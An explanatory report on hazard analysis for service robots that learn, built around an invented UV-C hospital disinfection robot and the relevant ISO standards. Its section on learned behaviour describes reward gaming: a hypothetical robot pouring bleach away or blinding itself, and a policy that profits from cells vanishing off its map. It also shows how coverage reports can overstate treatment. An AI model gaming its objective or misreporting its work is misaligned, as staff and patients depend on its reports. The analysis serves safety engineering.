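# Hazard analysis of service robots that learn: dwelling too long, missed areas, and what they reveal

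## Service robots that learn and the basic terms of hazard analysis

ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2014), defines a service robot as a robot that does useful tasks for people or equipment outside industrial production. Examples include patrol robots and robots that scrub airport floors, mow lawns, weed or spray crops, or disinfect hospitals. Under the same standard, a robot has some degree of autonomy, meaning that it can use its own state and sensor readings to do its task without human intervention.

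Many of these robots have to reach every part of a floor, a ward or a field and stay at each part for long enough, though not much longer. Hazard analysis means working out, preferably before anyone gets hurt, how such a machine could cause harm, how bad and how likely the harm would be, and what to do about it. Many of its methods were developed for machines that break. But a robot that runs on trained software can miss the same corner every night, or stay in one spot for minutes, while every motor and sensor works as specified.

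### Which parts learn

Several parts of a robot's software can be trained. Object detection identifies things such as a bed, a door or a person in camera images or laser scans. For example, IFR's *AP25*, an overview of disinfection robots by the International Federation of Robotics, describes the DeKonBot, a prototype from the German institute Fraunhofer IPA that recognises door handles, light switches and elevator buttons and then wipes them with disinfectant. Localisation estimates where the robot is on its map. The policy is the rule that chooses the next action, including where to go next. Engineers write this rule by hand for many cleaning robots, for instance to drive in parallel lanes from wall to wall, whereas a learned policy comes from training.

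It matters which of these goes wrong. A detection error gives the robot a false picture of the room, a localisation error makes it do the right thing in the wrong place, and a bad policy can pick the wrong action even when the picture and the position are correct. But the person who arrives in the morning sees the same result in each case, an untreated patch of floor.

Reinforcement learning is a common way to train such a policy. The designer writes a reward, a number that the training program computes after every action. For example, the reward might be one point for each patch of floor that has just received its full treatment, minus a small penalty for each second spent. The policy takes the robot's situation (position, battery charge, patches already done) as input and outputs an action. The training program runs the policy through many trial runs and adjusts it so that actions followed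 by high total reward become more frequent. Formally, it looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes late rewards count for less than early ones. Most of this usually happens in simulation, since ten thousand nightly runs in a real building would take 27 years and the early ones would involve many collisions. The designer therefore specifies a reward and a simulated building but not the route, so a reviewer cannot check the route by comparing code with the floor plan.

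### The example robot

The terms and methods are easier to follow with an example. The robot and ward in this one are invented, and the numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

A mobile robot with a UV-C (short-wave ultraviolet) lamp disinfects a hospital day ward at night, after the last patient has gone home. Its map divides the floor into 60 cells. Each cell needs 30 seconds of light, and only light given while the robot stands in that cell counts. The battery allows 30 minutes of treatment, ignoring driving time. Every second, a policy learned in simulation chooses whether the robot stays in its current cell or drives to another, and which one.

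Sixty cells at 30 seconds each take 1,800 seconds, which is the full 30 minutes of battery life. If the robot spends 90 seconds in one cell, it has 60 fewer seconds for the rest, and two other cells may get no time at all. A larger battery would leave a reserve, but the tight limit shows how staying too long in one place and missing another can be the same event.

UV-C kills microbes, or stops them from multiplying, by damaging their DNA and RNA. It also damages living cells in the outer layers of the human eye and skin, which can cause painful inflammation of the cornea and burns that resemble sunburn.

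Real disinfection robots share the relevant features. According to the IFR, UV-C treatment cannot take place with people present, and some newer designs use infrared sensors to detect a person and switch off the lamp. Some areas always remain shaded, and staff have to clean the critical ones by hand. Claus Risager, founder of the Danish manufacturer UVD Robots, told the federation that microbes survive if the light does not hit them directly or if they are too far away. He also said that cleaning staff often know little about microorganisms, so the robot has to be usable without that knowledge. That is reasonable product design, but it leaves staff dependent on the robot's report, because an untreated bedside table looks the same as a treated one.

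### From fault to risk control

Suppose a nurse leaves a curtain drawn around a bed one evening. The robot's object detector classifies the curtain as a wall, so cell 42, behind the curtain, drops out of the robot's set of reachable cells. The robot treats the remaining cells and reports 59 cells out of 59. The table applies the basic terms to this event.

| Term | Meaning | In the event |
|---|---|---|
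| Fault | A defect in a part, or in how someone designed or trained it | The detector's training images contained few drawn curtains, so it classifies this one as a wall |
| Failure mode | A way in which the robot or one of its functions does not do what it should | Cell 42 gets 0 of its 30 seconds |
| Hazard | A state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions | The bedside table in cell 42 still carries live microbes, and the staff take it for disinfected |
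| Harm | Injury or damage that actually happens | The next patient in that bed catches an infection |
| Risk | The combination of how probable the harm is and how severe | A serious infection, at a probability that depends on the curtain, the microbes and the patient |
| Risk control | A measure that removes a hazard or lowers its severity or likelihood | Software compares the report with a fixed list of 60 cells, and a cleaner wipes down whatever is missing before the ward opens |

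The rows are less closely linked than a table suggests. A missed cell in an empty corridor is a failure that involves hardly any hazard. A hazard can also arise without the robot failing, as when a cleaner walks in through an unlocked door while the lamp is on and the robot is treating the correct cell.

The term "fault" fits learned software worst. The detector runs its computation correctly, and nothing in it has broken since delivery. The defect is in the choice of training images, so checks that look for broken parts will miss it. *Development of Safe Autonomous Mobile Service Robots using an Active Integrated Approach* (Ertle, Voos and Söffker, 2010) describes one such check, a separate circuit board with its own batteries fitted to a small robot. The main computer sent the board a regular "heartbeat" signal, and if the signal stopped, the board cut the power to the drive motors. This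 is a good defence against a crashed computer, but it would not detect a robot that skips cell 42 every night, because the computer would still be sending the signal.

The table uses "hazard" for a state of the whole system, while ISO uses it more broadly for any "potential source of harm". Under ISO's definition, the UV-C lamp is a hazard even when it is switched off in a cupboard. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, describes the sequence in ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, in which a hazard becomes a hazardous situation once a person is exposed to it, and harm may follow. The table's sense is closer to ISO's hazardous situation. It is more useful for a robot whose parts all work, because the lamp is always dangerous and the analysis needs to identify when the robot,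 the ward and the people in it form a dangerous arrangement.

ISO defines risk as a combination of probability and severity but leaves the formula open. Ertle and colleagues multiply the two: risk = S × P, where P is the probability of the accident and S is its severity on a scale that ends at 1 for the worst case. The product is convenient, but it can give very different accidents the same score. A worst-case accident with a chance of one in a thousand scores 0.001, and so does a mishap a hundredth as severe with a chance of one in ten. Their idea of assigning risk to a situation, meaning the robot together with its surroundings, is more helpful for this report. The example robot therefore has different risk figures in a ward with curtains and a ward without them.

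### What ISO 12100 asks for

ISO 12100 is a type-A standard, a general one on which standards for particular machines build. According to the German standards body DIN, it gives procedures for identifying hazards, estimating and evaluating risks over the relevant phases of the machine's life, and eliminating the hazards or reducing the risks sufficiently. It also gives guidance on documenting and verifying this work. The designer first tries to make the machine inherently safe, then adds safeguards, and only then relies on information for the user. For the lamp, that would mean a shielded light source if one can do the job, then a sensor that switches the light off when someone comes in, and last a warning sign on the door.

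An assessment depends on the limits of use that the manufacturer sets. ISO (2019), in *Application guidelines*, its technical report on using ISO 13482, adds that the assessment must identify reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as starting the example robot on an afternoon when the ward is full. According to a note in the same report, the party responsible for altering the software beyond the specified limits must carry out a new risk assessment. ISO's example is the use of a non-medical robot for a medical task, which is very different from retraining a policy on last month's data. Whether retraining requires a new assessment seems to depend on how the manufacturer defined the limits, and a careful manufacturer would name the policy version in them.

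The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 still applies because its successor is only a draft. The German entry for that draft, DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), lists 14 September 2026 as the deadline for public comments, and Certifico, an Italian site on technical standards, lists 15 September as the close of ISO's voting. The standard does not cover damage to domestic animals, property or the environment. This exclusion hardly matters for the hospital robot, but a crop robot that sprays the same row for too long may cause only the kinds of damage that the standard excludes.

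### ISO 13482 and wrong autonomous decisions

ISO 13482 is a type-C standard, meaning that it covers a particular kind of machine and takes precedence over general standards where it deviates from them. ISO's catalogue lists the 2014 edition, which was reviewed and confirmed in 2020, as current. The second edition, listed as its replacement, is a final draft in the approval phase. Publication can follow soon after that phase, so it is worth checking the catalogue before starting an analysis late in 2026.

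The new edition is broader than the 2014 edition and fits the example better. The 2014 edition addresses personal care robots, in particular those that fetch and serve, physically assist a user or carry people. A disinfection robot is none of these, although ISO's 2019 report considers how to apply the standard to all service robots. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) only calls the 2014 edition a possible candidate for robots in public spaces. The new edition's 2024 draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), covers professional as well as personal service robots and has clauses on radiation and on localisation and navigation. It excludes medical devices, as well as cleaning robots that fall under certain other standards. The example robot would probably be in scope unless its manufacturer sold it as a medical device, but it is less clear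 whether a floor scrubber with an added UV-C lamp would be.

Both texts deal with autonomous decisions. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) lists "incorrect autonomous decisions and actions" among the hazards in the 2014 edition, next to battery charging and robot motion. BSI, the British standards body, explains the requirement in its consumer guide *Robots at your service*. The manufacturer should make wrong decisions rarer and limit the harm when one happens anyway. For example, a robot that carries people should make sure that its passenger is properly seated before it moves. ISO assigns the manufacturer full responsibility for what the robot does autonomously, and none to a user who operates it as intended. The 2019 report justifies this by noting that robots were then making only simple decisions, and it predicts that the clause will expand as robots become more autonomous.

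In the example ward, the robot makes a wrong autonomous decision when it leaves a cell after five seconds. The passenger in BSI's example would be hurt immediately, whereas a missed cell hurts someone days later, through an untreated bedside table, so the manufacturer has to make the connection explicit. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, argues that developers must express harms as checkable requirements before any learning component can ensure safety, and that success at the task does not establish safety. One such requirement for the example robot would be that every cell has received its 30 seconds before the ward opens, which a run that treats 59 cells well but misses another would fail. A second would be that the lamp is off whenever a person is in the ward.

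The standards leave the choice of method to the analyst. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) found that the robot standards of its time recommended classic risk management but gave no specific guidelines on analysis techniques. Most analysis of coverage failures uses two techniques. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) uses a table that lists each failure mode's causes, effects, ratings and remedies. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures to keep a system within safe limits.

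## What counts as dwelling too long or missing an area

To find either failure in a robot's log, an analyst needs a number for each cell and a limit to compare it with. The simplest number is the visit count, which is how often the robot enters the cell during a run. Time spent adds up the seconds over all those visits. For a UV-C robot, the microbes' survival depends on the dose, the light energy that reaches each unit of surface. *Development and Demonstration of a Wireless Ultraviolet Sensing Network for Dose Monitoring* gives dose as a time integral:

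D = ∫ E(t) dt

Here E is the irradiance, the power arriving per unit area at time t. If E is constant, the dose is E times the exposure time in seconds.

Suppose the example robot's lamp delivers 1 milliwatt per square centimetre (mW/cm²) to an unshaded surface in the robot's own cell, which gives a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²) in 30 seconds. Software can then check for both failures. The robot misses a cell if the dose there is below 30 mJ/cm² at the end of the run, and it dwells too long in a cell if it spends more than 60 seconds in it.

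The lower limit depends on the microbe and on how cautious the user is. Rodgers, Cremers and Bowles (2023), in *Description and results of a new method for assessing real-life performance*, tested a Dutch robot whose program also aims for at least 30 mJ/cm². Conroy, Thierauf and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Development and Path Planning for Indoor Ultraviolet Light Disinfection*, required 120.6 mJ/cm² in their simulations because they considered the COVID-19 virus fairly resistant. A surface that receives 40 mJ/cm² counts as covered under the first limit but missed under the second, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret unless the limit is given.

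An upper limit on dwell time can protect either the surface or the schedule. *Exploring the Applicability of Robot-Assisted UV Disinfection in Radiology* kept high doses away from medical equipment, including the tunnel of a CT scanner, in case UV-C degraded it. The example's 60-second limit protects the schedule, since a robot that reaches it has used up one other cell's time. The limit can also differ between cells. The cleaning robot in *SHIFT Planner* (2024) slows down on purpose over heavily soiled areas, which would count as a failure under a single limit for the whole floor.

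### Visiting a cell is not the same as treating it

Most coverage measures in robotics count visits. In *CleanUpBench* (2025), a benchmark for cleaning robots, the coverage ratio is the area the robot's chassis has swept divided by the total floor area it could drive on. This suits a sweeper, which cleans by passing over the floor, but it is misleading for a lamp, because a robot that crosses a cell in two seconds scores the same as one that stays for thirty.

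The time a surface needs also depends on its distance from the lamp, because irradiance from a small light source falls with the square of the distance. A surface 3 metres away needs nine times as long as one at 1 metre, as Nielsen (2020) notes in *Autonomous disinfecting robots join the front lines of the coronavirus battle*, written when he was chief executive of UVD Robots. If the example lamp delivers 1 mW/cm² at 1 metre, a surface at 3 metres receives only 3.3 mJ/cm² in 30 seconds and needs 270 seconds for its full dose.

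Shadow is worse than distance. Conroy and colleagues model the irradiance on a surface as

E = P cos α / (d² + h²) if the lamp has a clear line to the surface, and E = 0 if it does not,

where P is the strength of the lamp, α the angle at which the light strikes, d the horizontal distance and h half the height of the room. A longer stay does nothing for a surface where E is zero. In their simulation of one laboratory, a lamp near the centre shone for 99,937 seconds, almost 28 hours, and disinfected 41.65% of the room. A robot that stopped at several chosen points took 39,393 seconds and disinfected 99.48%. The model ignores reflected light, so real shadows are somewhat less dark than this.

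Hospital measurements support this. In *Effectiveness of ultraviolet–C robots in isolation room disinfection*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran a robot for five minutes on each side of the bed and measured the dose on nine surfaces after each of 30 patient stays. No dose registered in 51 of the 270 measurements. Call bells received a median of 330 mJ/cm², but no bedside table, telephone or remote control received more than 12. The overall median was 19.8 mJ/cm², so at the example's limit of 30 the robot missed at least half the surfaces, although it had completed every stop.

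Surfaces directly exposed to the light had 79.5% lower odds of having bacteria afterwards. Measured dose did not predict the culture results in the same statistical model, which is unexpected if dose is what kills bacteria. Chen and colleagues suggest that shadowing confounded the result and that most surfaces had already received enough light. The study is therefore stronger evidence that light fails to reach some surfaces than it is for any particular minimum dose.

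A floor cell contains many surfaces, and the analyst has to decide which one's irradiance should represent the cell. Conroy and colleagues propose a cautious rule, called pessimistic irradiance, that uses the lowest irradiance anywhere in the cell. For the ward, that could mean the lowest irradiance among a list of surfaces that patients touch. A timer alone is a weak check on dose even for an unshaded surface, because lamps fade. *Surface Disinfection using Ultraviolet Light with a Mobile Manipulation Robot* (2021) reports that the irradiance of a robot's UV light dropped by about 2.46 watts per square metre within ten minutes. The same drop in the example lamp would cut a 30-second dose from 30 to about 23 mJ/cm², and every cell would be underdosed even though its timer was correct.

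### The time budget

The example robot's tight battery makes the cost of an overstay easy to calculate. If the robot spends 300 of its 1,800 seconds in one cell, 1,500 seconds remain, enough for 50 others. It therefore treats 51 cells and leaves 9 untreated, which is 15% of the ward. In general, with T seconds in one cell and a reserve of R seconds in the battery, the number of cells lost is

(T − 30 − R) / 30, rounded up, or zero if the result is negative.

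With 300 seconds of reserve battery, enough to cover the whole overstay, the robot would still have dwelt too long, but it would not have missed any area.

The formula assumes that the robot finishes each cell before moving on. If it instead divides the 1,500 seconds evenly among the other 59 cells, each gets about 25 seconds and all 59 fall short. Coverage drops from 85% to under 2%, although the total shortfall is the same. A report should therefore give the missing seconds for each cell as well as the number of cells below the limit.

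A robot can also miss cells without staying much too long in any one of them. Suppose it stays 35 seconds in each cell instead of 30. After 51 cells it has 15 seconds left, and again 9 cells go without their full treatment. No stay is close to the 60-second limit, so checking each cell separately would not detect the problem. Analysts also need a limit on the total surplus time. A miss can also happen with no surplus at all, as in the earlier example of the drawn curtain, where cell 42 gets no light and no other cell gets too much.

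### Repeated misses, planned exclusions and reported coverage

A miss is single if the cell gets its dose on the other nights, and repeated if the same cell falls short in several runs. Average coverage doesn't distinguish the two. If the robot covers 59 of 60 cells every night for thirty nights, it could have missed thirty different cells once each, which delays each cell's treatment by a day. It could also have missed cell 42 every night, which leaves one bedside table untreated for the whole month. The log therefore has to keep a history for every cell.

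Some areas go untreated because someone decided they should. Rodgers and colleagues studied a robot whose manufacturer claims adequate disinfection only for smooth, unshaded surfaces below elbow height. They put plates of bacteria on 32 such surfaces. Bacteria fell at least 100,000-fold on 31 plates, and other growth had contaminated the last one. Of 18 plates in shaded or higher places, 5 fell short of that reduction, at spots such as the inside of an open cupboard and the back of a handle. Rodgers and colleagues conclude that staff must identify these areas and disinfect them by hand. This is a proper planned exclusion because someone has chosen the area in advance, recorded it and arranged another treatment for it.

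Algorithms also exclude areas, and these exclusions are easier to overlook. *Coverage Path Planning* (Shen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for covering an area by robot, notes that an early method called spanning tree covering leaves partly blocked cells uncovered. The algorithm's designers knew this, but if the ward's cleaners don't, the strip beside each cupboard is an unplanned exclusion for them, and the robot will miss it every night until someone moves the cupboard.

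The robot's report can overstate coverage in two ways. True coverage is the number of cells that received their dose divided by the number on a fixed list. Reported coverage is the number of cells the robot has marked as treated divided by the number it has marked as reachable. The drawn curtain wrongly lowers the count of reachable cells. A localisation error can wrongly raise the count of treated cells if the robot treats cell 17 twice but records one visit as cell 18.

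*TRACE* (2026) presents a planner for unknown buildings and a proof that it leaves no obstacle-free cell uncovered. The proof applies to cells on the robot's map, so it does not guarantee that the robot covers the actual floor. When the researchers added sensor and position errors in simulation, they measured coverage against the robot's actual path and the actual obstacles.

A ward has no such perfect record, so it needs measurements that do not depend on the robot's map. Rodgers and colleagues placed strips that change colour with UV-C exposure beside their plates. A robot's failure message is less independent. Nielsen says his company's robot repeats a validated disinfection run precisely and issues a "fail report" if it does not. Such a report can reveal a skipped stop, but probably not that a nurse has moved a bedside table into a shadow since the validation.

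Keeping the list fixed helps even when the map is bad. Conroy and colleagues tested six rooms in simulation, and in one of them their software made an obstacle slightly too large, which cut the robot off from half the room. Their pessimistic method disinfected 72% of that room and at least 98% of each of the others. The error was visible because they counted the inaccessible part against the score. A score based only on what the robot could reach might not have shown it.

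### When a failure is a hazard

A missed cell or a long stay is a hazard only if it could realistically lead to harm; otherwise it is poor performance. The same failure can be either, depending on the robot's job.

| Robot | Dwelling too long | Missing an area |
|---|---|---|
| Home vacuum | Worn carpet or a flat battery; poor performance | Dust; poor performance in most homes |
| Floor scrubber that leaves water | A wet patch; a hazard when people walk there | Dirt; a hazard if it is a slippery spill that staff believe is gone |
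| UV-C robot | Possible damage to equipment, and less time for other cells | A hazard if staff take the surface for disinfected |
| Patrol robot | Late arrival everywhere else; a hazard if a fire can start there | A hazard if nobody else watches the area |
| Crop-treatment robot | Too much chemical; a hazard if it reaches people, otherwise crop or soil damage | Surviving weeds or pests; usually lost yield |

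A patrol robot has to look at each place repeatedly, so it has missed an area when too much time has passed since its last look. *Fast-Revisit Coverage Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Patrol Robots* (Kachavarapu, Doernbach and Gerndt, 2025) was written with waste sites in mind, where fires can start spontaneously. In simulation, the robot completed a loop of a warehouse in about 420 seconds, and its camera covered 94% to 96% of the floor. If the robot stops at a gate for an extra 300 seconds, the interval between looks at the rest of the loop grows to about 720 seconds. A fire that starts just after the robot has passed can then burn for about 12 minutes instead of 7 before the robot returns.

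For the crop robot, the answer depends on which losses count. According to Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, the autonomous-vehicle safety standard UL 4600 counts damage to property and the environment as losses, unlike ISO 12100. A sprayer that ruins a row of lettuce has caused a loss under UL 4600 but has only performed badly under ISO 12100. The analyst should choose which definition to use before judging individual failures.

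A missed surface in a hospital is the hardest case. The robot adds nothing harmful to the surface, since the microbes were there before the run. One could argue that it has only failed to help, like a vacuum cleaner that leaves dust under a sofa.

But the argument is incomplete, because people may clean less after the robot has run. Without the robot, a cleaner would have disinfected the bedside table by hand. If the robot misses the table but reports a complete run, the cleaner may skip it, and the next patient is then worse off than without the robot. A useful test is whether anyone would have acted differently had they known about the miss. If so, people are relying on the treatment, and the miss is a hazard.

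Identical robots can get different results on this test. In the study by Chen and colleagues, manual disinfection followed the robot, so staff were due to clean the 51 surfaces without any measured dose anyway. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for LightStrike+* (2023), a US regulatory document on one whole-room device, defines such devices as reducing microbes on medical device surfaces "following cleaning and disinfection". In a hospital that keeps to this order, a miss removes an extra layer of protection and is closer to poor performance than to a hazard. If the hospital later cuts back on manual work because the robot seems reliable, the same miss becomes a hazard even though the software hasn't changed.

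Manufacturers cannot observe or control this reliance, but they still have to consider it. People buy a disinfection robot to disinfect things, so some reliance is reasonably foreseeable, and a line in the manual telling staff not to rely on the robot would be a weak defence. US regulation already covers effectiveness as well as safety. Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Classifies Whole-Room Microbial-Reduction Devices as Class II for Enhanced Regulation* lists effectiveness across the claimed treatment area among the regulator's controls, along with the risks of human exposure.

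Classifying a missed area as a hazard does not mean that an infection is likely. *The use of a UV-C disinfection robot in the routine cleaning process* says only that a contaminated hospital environment may be a source of infections.

### Unsafe without a fault

ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard published in 2022, covers systems that are dangerous even though nothing in them has failed. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Koopman and Widen contrast it with the older ISO 26262, which defines a hazard as a potential source of harm from malfunctioning behaviour. ISO 21448 adds harm from functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency can lie in the specification, if it is incomplete, or in performance, if the system's technical abilities are too limited. It leads to hazardous behaviour only in a particular circumstance, called the triggering condition.

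In the curtain example, the detector's poor recognition of drawn curtains is a performance insufficiency, and a nurse leaving one drawn is the triggering condition. The requirement to treat all *reachable* cells is also an insufficiency of specification, because it lets the robot pass with 59 out of 59. In the earlier example, "fault" had a broad sense that included design defects, so the detector's training counted as one. ISO 21448 distinguishes faults from insufficiencies because they need different remedies. Replacing the detector with an identical one would not improve its recognition of drawn curtains.

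The standard covers road vehicles, so makers of service robots can borrow from it but not apply it directly. Robotaxis in San Francisco provide a real example of dwelling too long. Koopman and Widen describe how they stopped when they could not handle a situation safely. Stopping reduced the risk of a crash, but some of the vehicles obstructed emergency crews. The fire department eventually reported 74 incidents involving various kinds of interference. None definitively led to an injury, but delaying emergency crews is clearly a safety problem.

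Separating faults from insufficiencies means keeping two frameworks and their documents consistent, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the extra effort this takes. The boundary between a fault and an insufficiency can also be unclear. A dim lamp may be worn out, which is a fault, or it may be fading as all lamps of its type do, which is an insufficiency because the designer should have allowed for it.

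A more serious objection is that the wider view produces too many entries to review carefully. If every shortfall is a hazard, the example ward has 60 possible misses and 60 possible overstays. With ten site conditions, such as a drawn curtain or a weak battery, that makes 1,200 entries, not counting combinations. Most would concern bits of corridor, and reviewers who have read 900 trivial entries are likely to skim an important one, such as a missed bedside table.

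Koopman and Widen do not think designers can assess every such risk before release. For harms that arise from a vehicle's place in wider traffic, they prefer constraints on behaviour. For example, a robotaxi should leave the travel lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk its software calculates. A constraint for the ward might be that no patient gets a bed until every listed surface around it has received its dose or a cleaner has disinfected it by hand. This would apply whether the robot missed a surface because of the curtain, the weak battery or a cause nobody has thought of.

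The analyst can use the constraint to decide which misses need the most attention, but still needs hazard analysis to work out how the robot might violate it. Misses around the beds get a full analysis, and a missed corridor cell goes into the maintenance log as poor performance. This division is valid only while the ward stays the same. If the hospital puts a bed in the corridor during a busy week, someone on the ward has to add the cells around it to the list.

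## How learned behaviour produces these failures

A learned policy can leave the same bedside table untreated every night because of its reward, its inputs or the buildings in its training simulation. Detection errors can have the same effect under any policy. If the policy stays fixed after delivery, it produces similar routes on similar nights, so a gap in one run tends to recur in the next.

### Rewards for activity

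Suppose the designer of the ward robot gives the policy 1/30 of a point for every second of UV-C light in any cell. A complete run earns 60 points, but so does a run in which the lamp shines on cell 1 for the whole 30 minutes. If driving carries any penalty, the second run scores higher, and training moves the policy towards standing still. The reward described earlier, one point for each fully treated cell, avoids this.

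*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described this problem using a hypothetical office cleaning robot. If the designer measures success by how much bleach the robot uses, the robot could score well by pouring bleach down the drain. If the reward is for seeing no mess, the robot could switch off its own vision. The drawn curtain in the ward works much like the second example. A policy that loses points for every untreated cell on the robot's map scores better once the curtain has removed cell 42 from that map.

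Published coverage rewards are more carefully designed, but they often count visits. The reward in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Energy-Aware Coverage Path Planning for Precision Agriculture* (2026) includes +1 for a new cell, −1 for returning to an old one and −3 if the robot lacks the energy to reach a charger. Counting visits suits a farm machine that treats the ground as it drives over it, but not a UV-C lamp, which has to shine on a surface long enough to disinfect it.

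### Thin strips beside finished lanes

A robot rewarded for covering new area can still leave gaps. In *Learning Coverage Paths in Unknown Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jonnarth, Zhao and Felsberg (2023) trained a policy in simulation to mow areas it had no map of. The policy used the map built so far and readings from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Every half second, the policy chose a forward speed and a turning speed.

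When the reward depended only on newly covered area, the policy avoided overlapping its earlier lanes because overlap earned less immediate reward. This left a thin uncovered strip beside the finished lane. Going back for the strip took time and earned little, so training was slow to correct the behaviour.

The researchers added a second term based on total variation, a measure of how ragged the covered area is:

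V = Σ √(|xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ|² + |xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ|²)

Here x is 1 for a covered square of the map and 0 for an uncovered one, and the sum runs over all squares. V is roughly the length of the edge between covered and uncovered floor. An uncovered strip one square wide and ten long, surrounded by mown ground, adds about 21 to V. The new term adds points when V falls and subtracts them when V rises, so mowing the strip earns more points than its area alone would.

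With this term, the policy covered 97.8% of the mowing area in 1,500 seconds, compared with 85.1% without it. The gain was much smaller in exploration, where the robot only has to bring each point within sensor range. There, coverage after 1,000 seconds was 93.0% with the term and 91.5% without it. Covering new ground usually lengthens the edge at first, which the term penalises. Jonnarth and colleagues note that if this penalty outweighs the area reward on average, the best behaviour is to stand still. A designer who tries to prevent missed strips by setting the term's weight too high could therefore get a robot that dwells too long.

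Even the improved policy was slow to cover the last areas. Over six test maps, it took a total of 310 minutes to reach 90% coverage and 409 minutes to reach 99%. A hand-written planner that also had to discover the map took 448 and 498 minutes. The learned policy was faster overall, but it took 99 minutes to get from 90% to 99%, compared with 50 for the planner. The measurements stop at 99%, so they do not show how long the policy would take to cover the rest, or whether it ever would.

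### When a far cell is not worth the trip

A policy can also skip a cell because its reward favours ending the run over treating that cell. Suppose the ward robot has treated 59 cells, and cell 60 is at the end of a corridor, 45 seconds away. Treatment takes another 30 seconds, so the robot would earn the point for that cell 75 seconds from now. The reward is one point per finished cell minus 0.01 for each second. The policy can also end the run immediately, which scores 0 because no further points or penalties follow.

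With a discount factor γ per second, fetching the cell scores

γ⁷⁵ − 0.01 × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁷⁴)

| Discount factor γ | Value of the point | Time penalties | Score for fetching | Score for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 1.00 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.93 | 0.72 | +0.20 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.53 | −0.06 | 0 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the highest-scoring policy leaves cell 60 untreated. The break-even time for the last cell is about 69 seconds, including treatment, so every night the policy skips any last cell that takes longer. At γ = 1, the break-even time would be 100 seconds.

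Discounting alone would not cause this. Without the time penalty, fetching the cell would score 0.47, compared with 0 for stopping. The failure also depends on the penalty ending when the robot stops. If the penalty of 0.01 per second continued until the robot had treated every cell, a policy that never fetched cell 60 would lose a full discounted point, and fetching it would score higher. Jonnarth and colleagues use a reward roughly like this, with a penalty that continues until the robot reaches the target coverage or has gone 1,000 steps without covering anything new.

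But their target during training was between 90% and 99%, so training gave the policy no incentive to cover the remainder. *RL-Based Coverage Path Planning for Deformable Objects on 3D Surfaces* (2026), which trains a robot to wipe curved surfaces such as the back of a human model, typically uses the same range. The stated reason is that the robot might otherwise waste too much time on boundaries and hard-to-reach places. This is sensible for efficient training, but with a 95% target the ward robot could finish after 57 of its 60 cells. The three it leaves would probably be the hardest to reach and the same ones each time.

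Heydari, Saha and Ganapathy (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Coverage Path Planning with Implicit Cellular Decomposition*, treat coverage as an optimal stopping problem, in which the robot weighs further coverage against the time or energy it would take. On that view, leaving cell 60 untreated is correct for the objective the designer set, so some would not call it an error. But an untreated bedside table poses the same risk to the next patient even if it is 45 seconds away from the robot.

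Even the length of a time step can change this trade-off. With γ = 0.99 per step, a reward point one minute away counts for 0.30 if steps last half a second, but only 0.02 if they last 0.15 seconds. Jonnarth, Johansson and Felsberg (2024), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents for Online Coverage Path Planning*, compared the two step lengths in simulation. The shorter steps raised the average time to 90% coverage from 6.0 to 7.1 minutes, and the time to 99% from 9.1 to 12.7. They suggest heavier discounting as one explanation. Another is that the policy had completed fewer practice runs, because each run used more steps.

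### Too little memory

If a fixed policy always produces the same action for the same inputs, a robot that returns to an earlier position with identical inputs will repeat the same loop until something changes. A record of treated floor usually breaks the loop, because each newly treated cell changes the inputs. The record helps less once all the nearby floor has been treated. If the policy's inputs cover only the robot's immediate surroundings, they then contain no information about where the remaining floor is, and the robot has to pick a direction at random.

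To avoid this, Jonnarth, Zhao and Felsberg supplied their policy with maps at four scales, the largest covering a square 76.8 metres across. In the coarse maps, a partly covered cell could contain either untreated floor or a cupboard, so they added a map of the frontier, the line where covered floor meets uncovered floor that the robot can reach. A coarse cell counts as frontier if it contains any part of that line, so even a small leftover patch remains visible from far away. Without the frontier map, mowing coverage after 1,500 seconds fell from 97.8% to 72.6%, a larger drop than from removing the total-variation term.

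Poor planning over long distances can leave a whole region uncovered. In *Critic-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Coverage Path Planning* (2026), the researchers barred the learned policy from entering any cell twice. In its failed runs, the policy covered one part of the area and used up the cells in the passage to the rest, which it then could not reach. Twelve hand-written methods that could revisit cells covered every test map completely, although their routes were less efficient. The comparison doesn't isolate learning as the cause, because the policy chose a bad order and the ban on revisits then kept it from recovering.

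### Buildings unlike the training ones

If every simulated ward has its beds against the wall, the policy gets no practice at going round a bed in the middle of a room. It may still manage, but its training score doesn't measure whether it can. Jonnarth, Zhao and Felsberg tried to reduce this problem by training on a mix of fixed maps and randomly generated floor plans, and they tested their policy on maps it had not seen.

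The 2024 follow-up tested a policy on a real robotic mower in a 12-by-12-metre indoor arena. Cameras tracked the mower's position precisely, while the obstacles and lidar readings were simulated. On six new maps, the policy needed an average of 9.1 minutes to reach 99% coverage in simulation and 10.6 minutes on the real mower. Real wheels take time to change speed, and the computer takes time to respond. When the mower updated its actions as fast as it could, about every 15 milliseconds, the average fell to 8.3 minutes.

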